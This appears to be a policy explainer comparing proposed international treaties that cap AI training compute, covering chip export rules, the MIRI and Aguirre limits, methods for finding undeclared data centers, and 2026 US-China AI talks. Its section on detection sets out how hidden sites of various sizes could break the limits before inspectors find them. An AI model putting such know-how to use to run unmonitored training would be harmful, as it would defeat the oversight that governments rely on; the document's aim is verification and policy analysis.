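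The draft does not limit data-center construction, though its governing council could cap chip production. A company could build in Ohio, Norway or Malaysia, but the same limit on large training runs would apply in all three, so it would gain nothing by moving a run from one to another. A shared limit would close the gap for a government that wants to slow AI, but it would not help with noise or electricity bills.

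### Countries outside the treaty

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members, and even sales of ordinary advanced chips to them would need authorisation. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, which gives countries a reason to join. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need American and Chinese consent even between members, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave.

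Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors would monitor them, although members could ban this too. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take other steps to disrupt the project, a response with no counterpart in the Montreal Protocol.

The treaty would need to cover Taiwan's chipmakers, but China would be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a separate member. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a similar arrangement has been proposed for chips.

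### Looser limits and objections to both

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, including MIRI's. One of the looser proposals is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a limit 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, and require licences for runs of 10²⁵ or more. It would also cap processing speed at 10²⁰ operations per second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic.

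Aguirre's limits would require companies to give up much less, so governments might accept them more easily. Scher and colleagues argue for caution because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would take 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

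More efficient training methods would also erode MIRI's limit, so its draft restricts research into them as well. Anyone who values open science will probably find this the hardest part to accept. MIRI says restricting research is normally a bad idea but thinks the treaty would fail without it.

They concede that the treaty has other drawbacks. It would give up some benefits of AI and end the American lead, and inspections could expose trade secrets. They also concede that a government could misuse its new powers to track chips and researchers, but argue that a company or state that controlled a superintelligence could become far more oppressive.

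Smaller countries might object to the approval process. A French company would need written consent from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, for a training run that 16 H100s could finish in just over a week. The draft allows other countries onto the governing council but doesn't promise any of them a seat.

Both proposals leave chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start a large training run quickly. MIRI acknowledges that dismantling the chips and the factories might delay such a country by a decade or more. Its proposal keeps both so that people can go on using today's AI, and relies on inspectors to give other countries enough warning to respond.

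### Finding undeclared data centers

Inspectors can monitor only the sites they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of a treaty to fail as the size limit falls.

Sales records are a good place to start. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Its public catalogue of large data centers gives the location of only 15% of the chips, but it was not meant to cover smaller sites. The researchers think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests examining customs data, and governments could also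 examine the records of companies that supply cooling and other specialised equipment.

Satellites can find large sites by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data center above 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10,000-chip estimate rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a satellite is unlikely to distinguish an AI data center from an ordinary one.

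Utilities can look for data centers among customers that draw a lot of power around the clock, but smelters, chip factories and Bitcoin mines also fit that pattern. One estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide (a 70% confidence range), and it probably misses some in China. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, far too many to inspect without other evidence. Capacity spread across many sites is generally harder to count than the same capacity on one site.

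Inspectors could then visit suspicious sites at short notice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests copying a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare nuclear facilities with their design documents. In a data center, this check could reveal a hidden room. Informants could report sites that leave few other traces, especially if the treaty protected and rewarded them. MIRI researchers think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for advanced AI research, so governments could interview many of them.

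The table combines rough judgements about detection from the MIRI paper with a calculation of how long a site would take to break each limit. The calculation uses the chip speed from the paper's 16-chip example.

| Site (H100s or equivalent) | Time to reach MIRI's limit, 10²⁴ | Time to reach Aguirre's limit, 10²⁷ | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | Probably fairly easy |
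| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | Quite difficult below this size |

A looser limit is therefore much easier to verify. Breaking Aguirre's limit within a year would take more than 30,000 H100s, while a site with 1,000 could break MIRI's limit in less than two weeks. These judgements assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even deliberately concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out, though the largest would be difficult to hide.

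An agreement that halted only construction of large data centers would be easier to check. The building site for a 100 MW data center is visible for a year or more before any chips arrive, so other governments would have time to object.

### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI risks, but neither has announced a plan to negotiate limits on compute. Their trade negotiators held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

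Describing the agenda on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release and ways to keep humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Bessent did not mention chip registration, training limits or data center construction.

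Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

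Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the dialogue to produce a system for reporting incidents rather than comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations now allow, but said talks could still help build confidence. MIRI researchers also propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, so an incident channel could be a small first step towards a treaty.

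Trump has ruled out any much larger agreement for now. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Democrats in Congress may want more, but the president negotiates treaties, and Trump's term runs until January 2029.

American chip policy also conflicts with the bargain in MIRI's draft, which would let China buy American-designed chips if it accepted monitoring. Washington is tightening its restrictions on China without offering to lift them in exchange for limits on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent said on 20 November that American labs needed to keep their lead over China. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions.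 The presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
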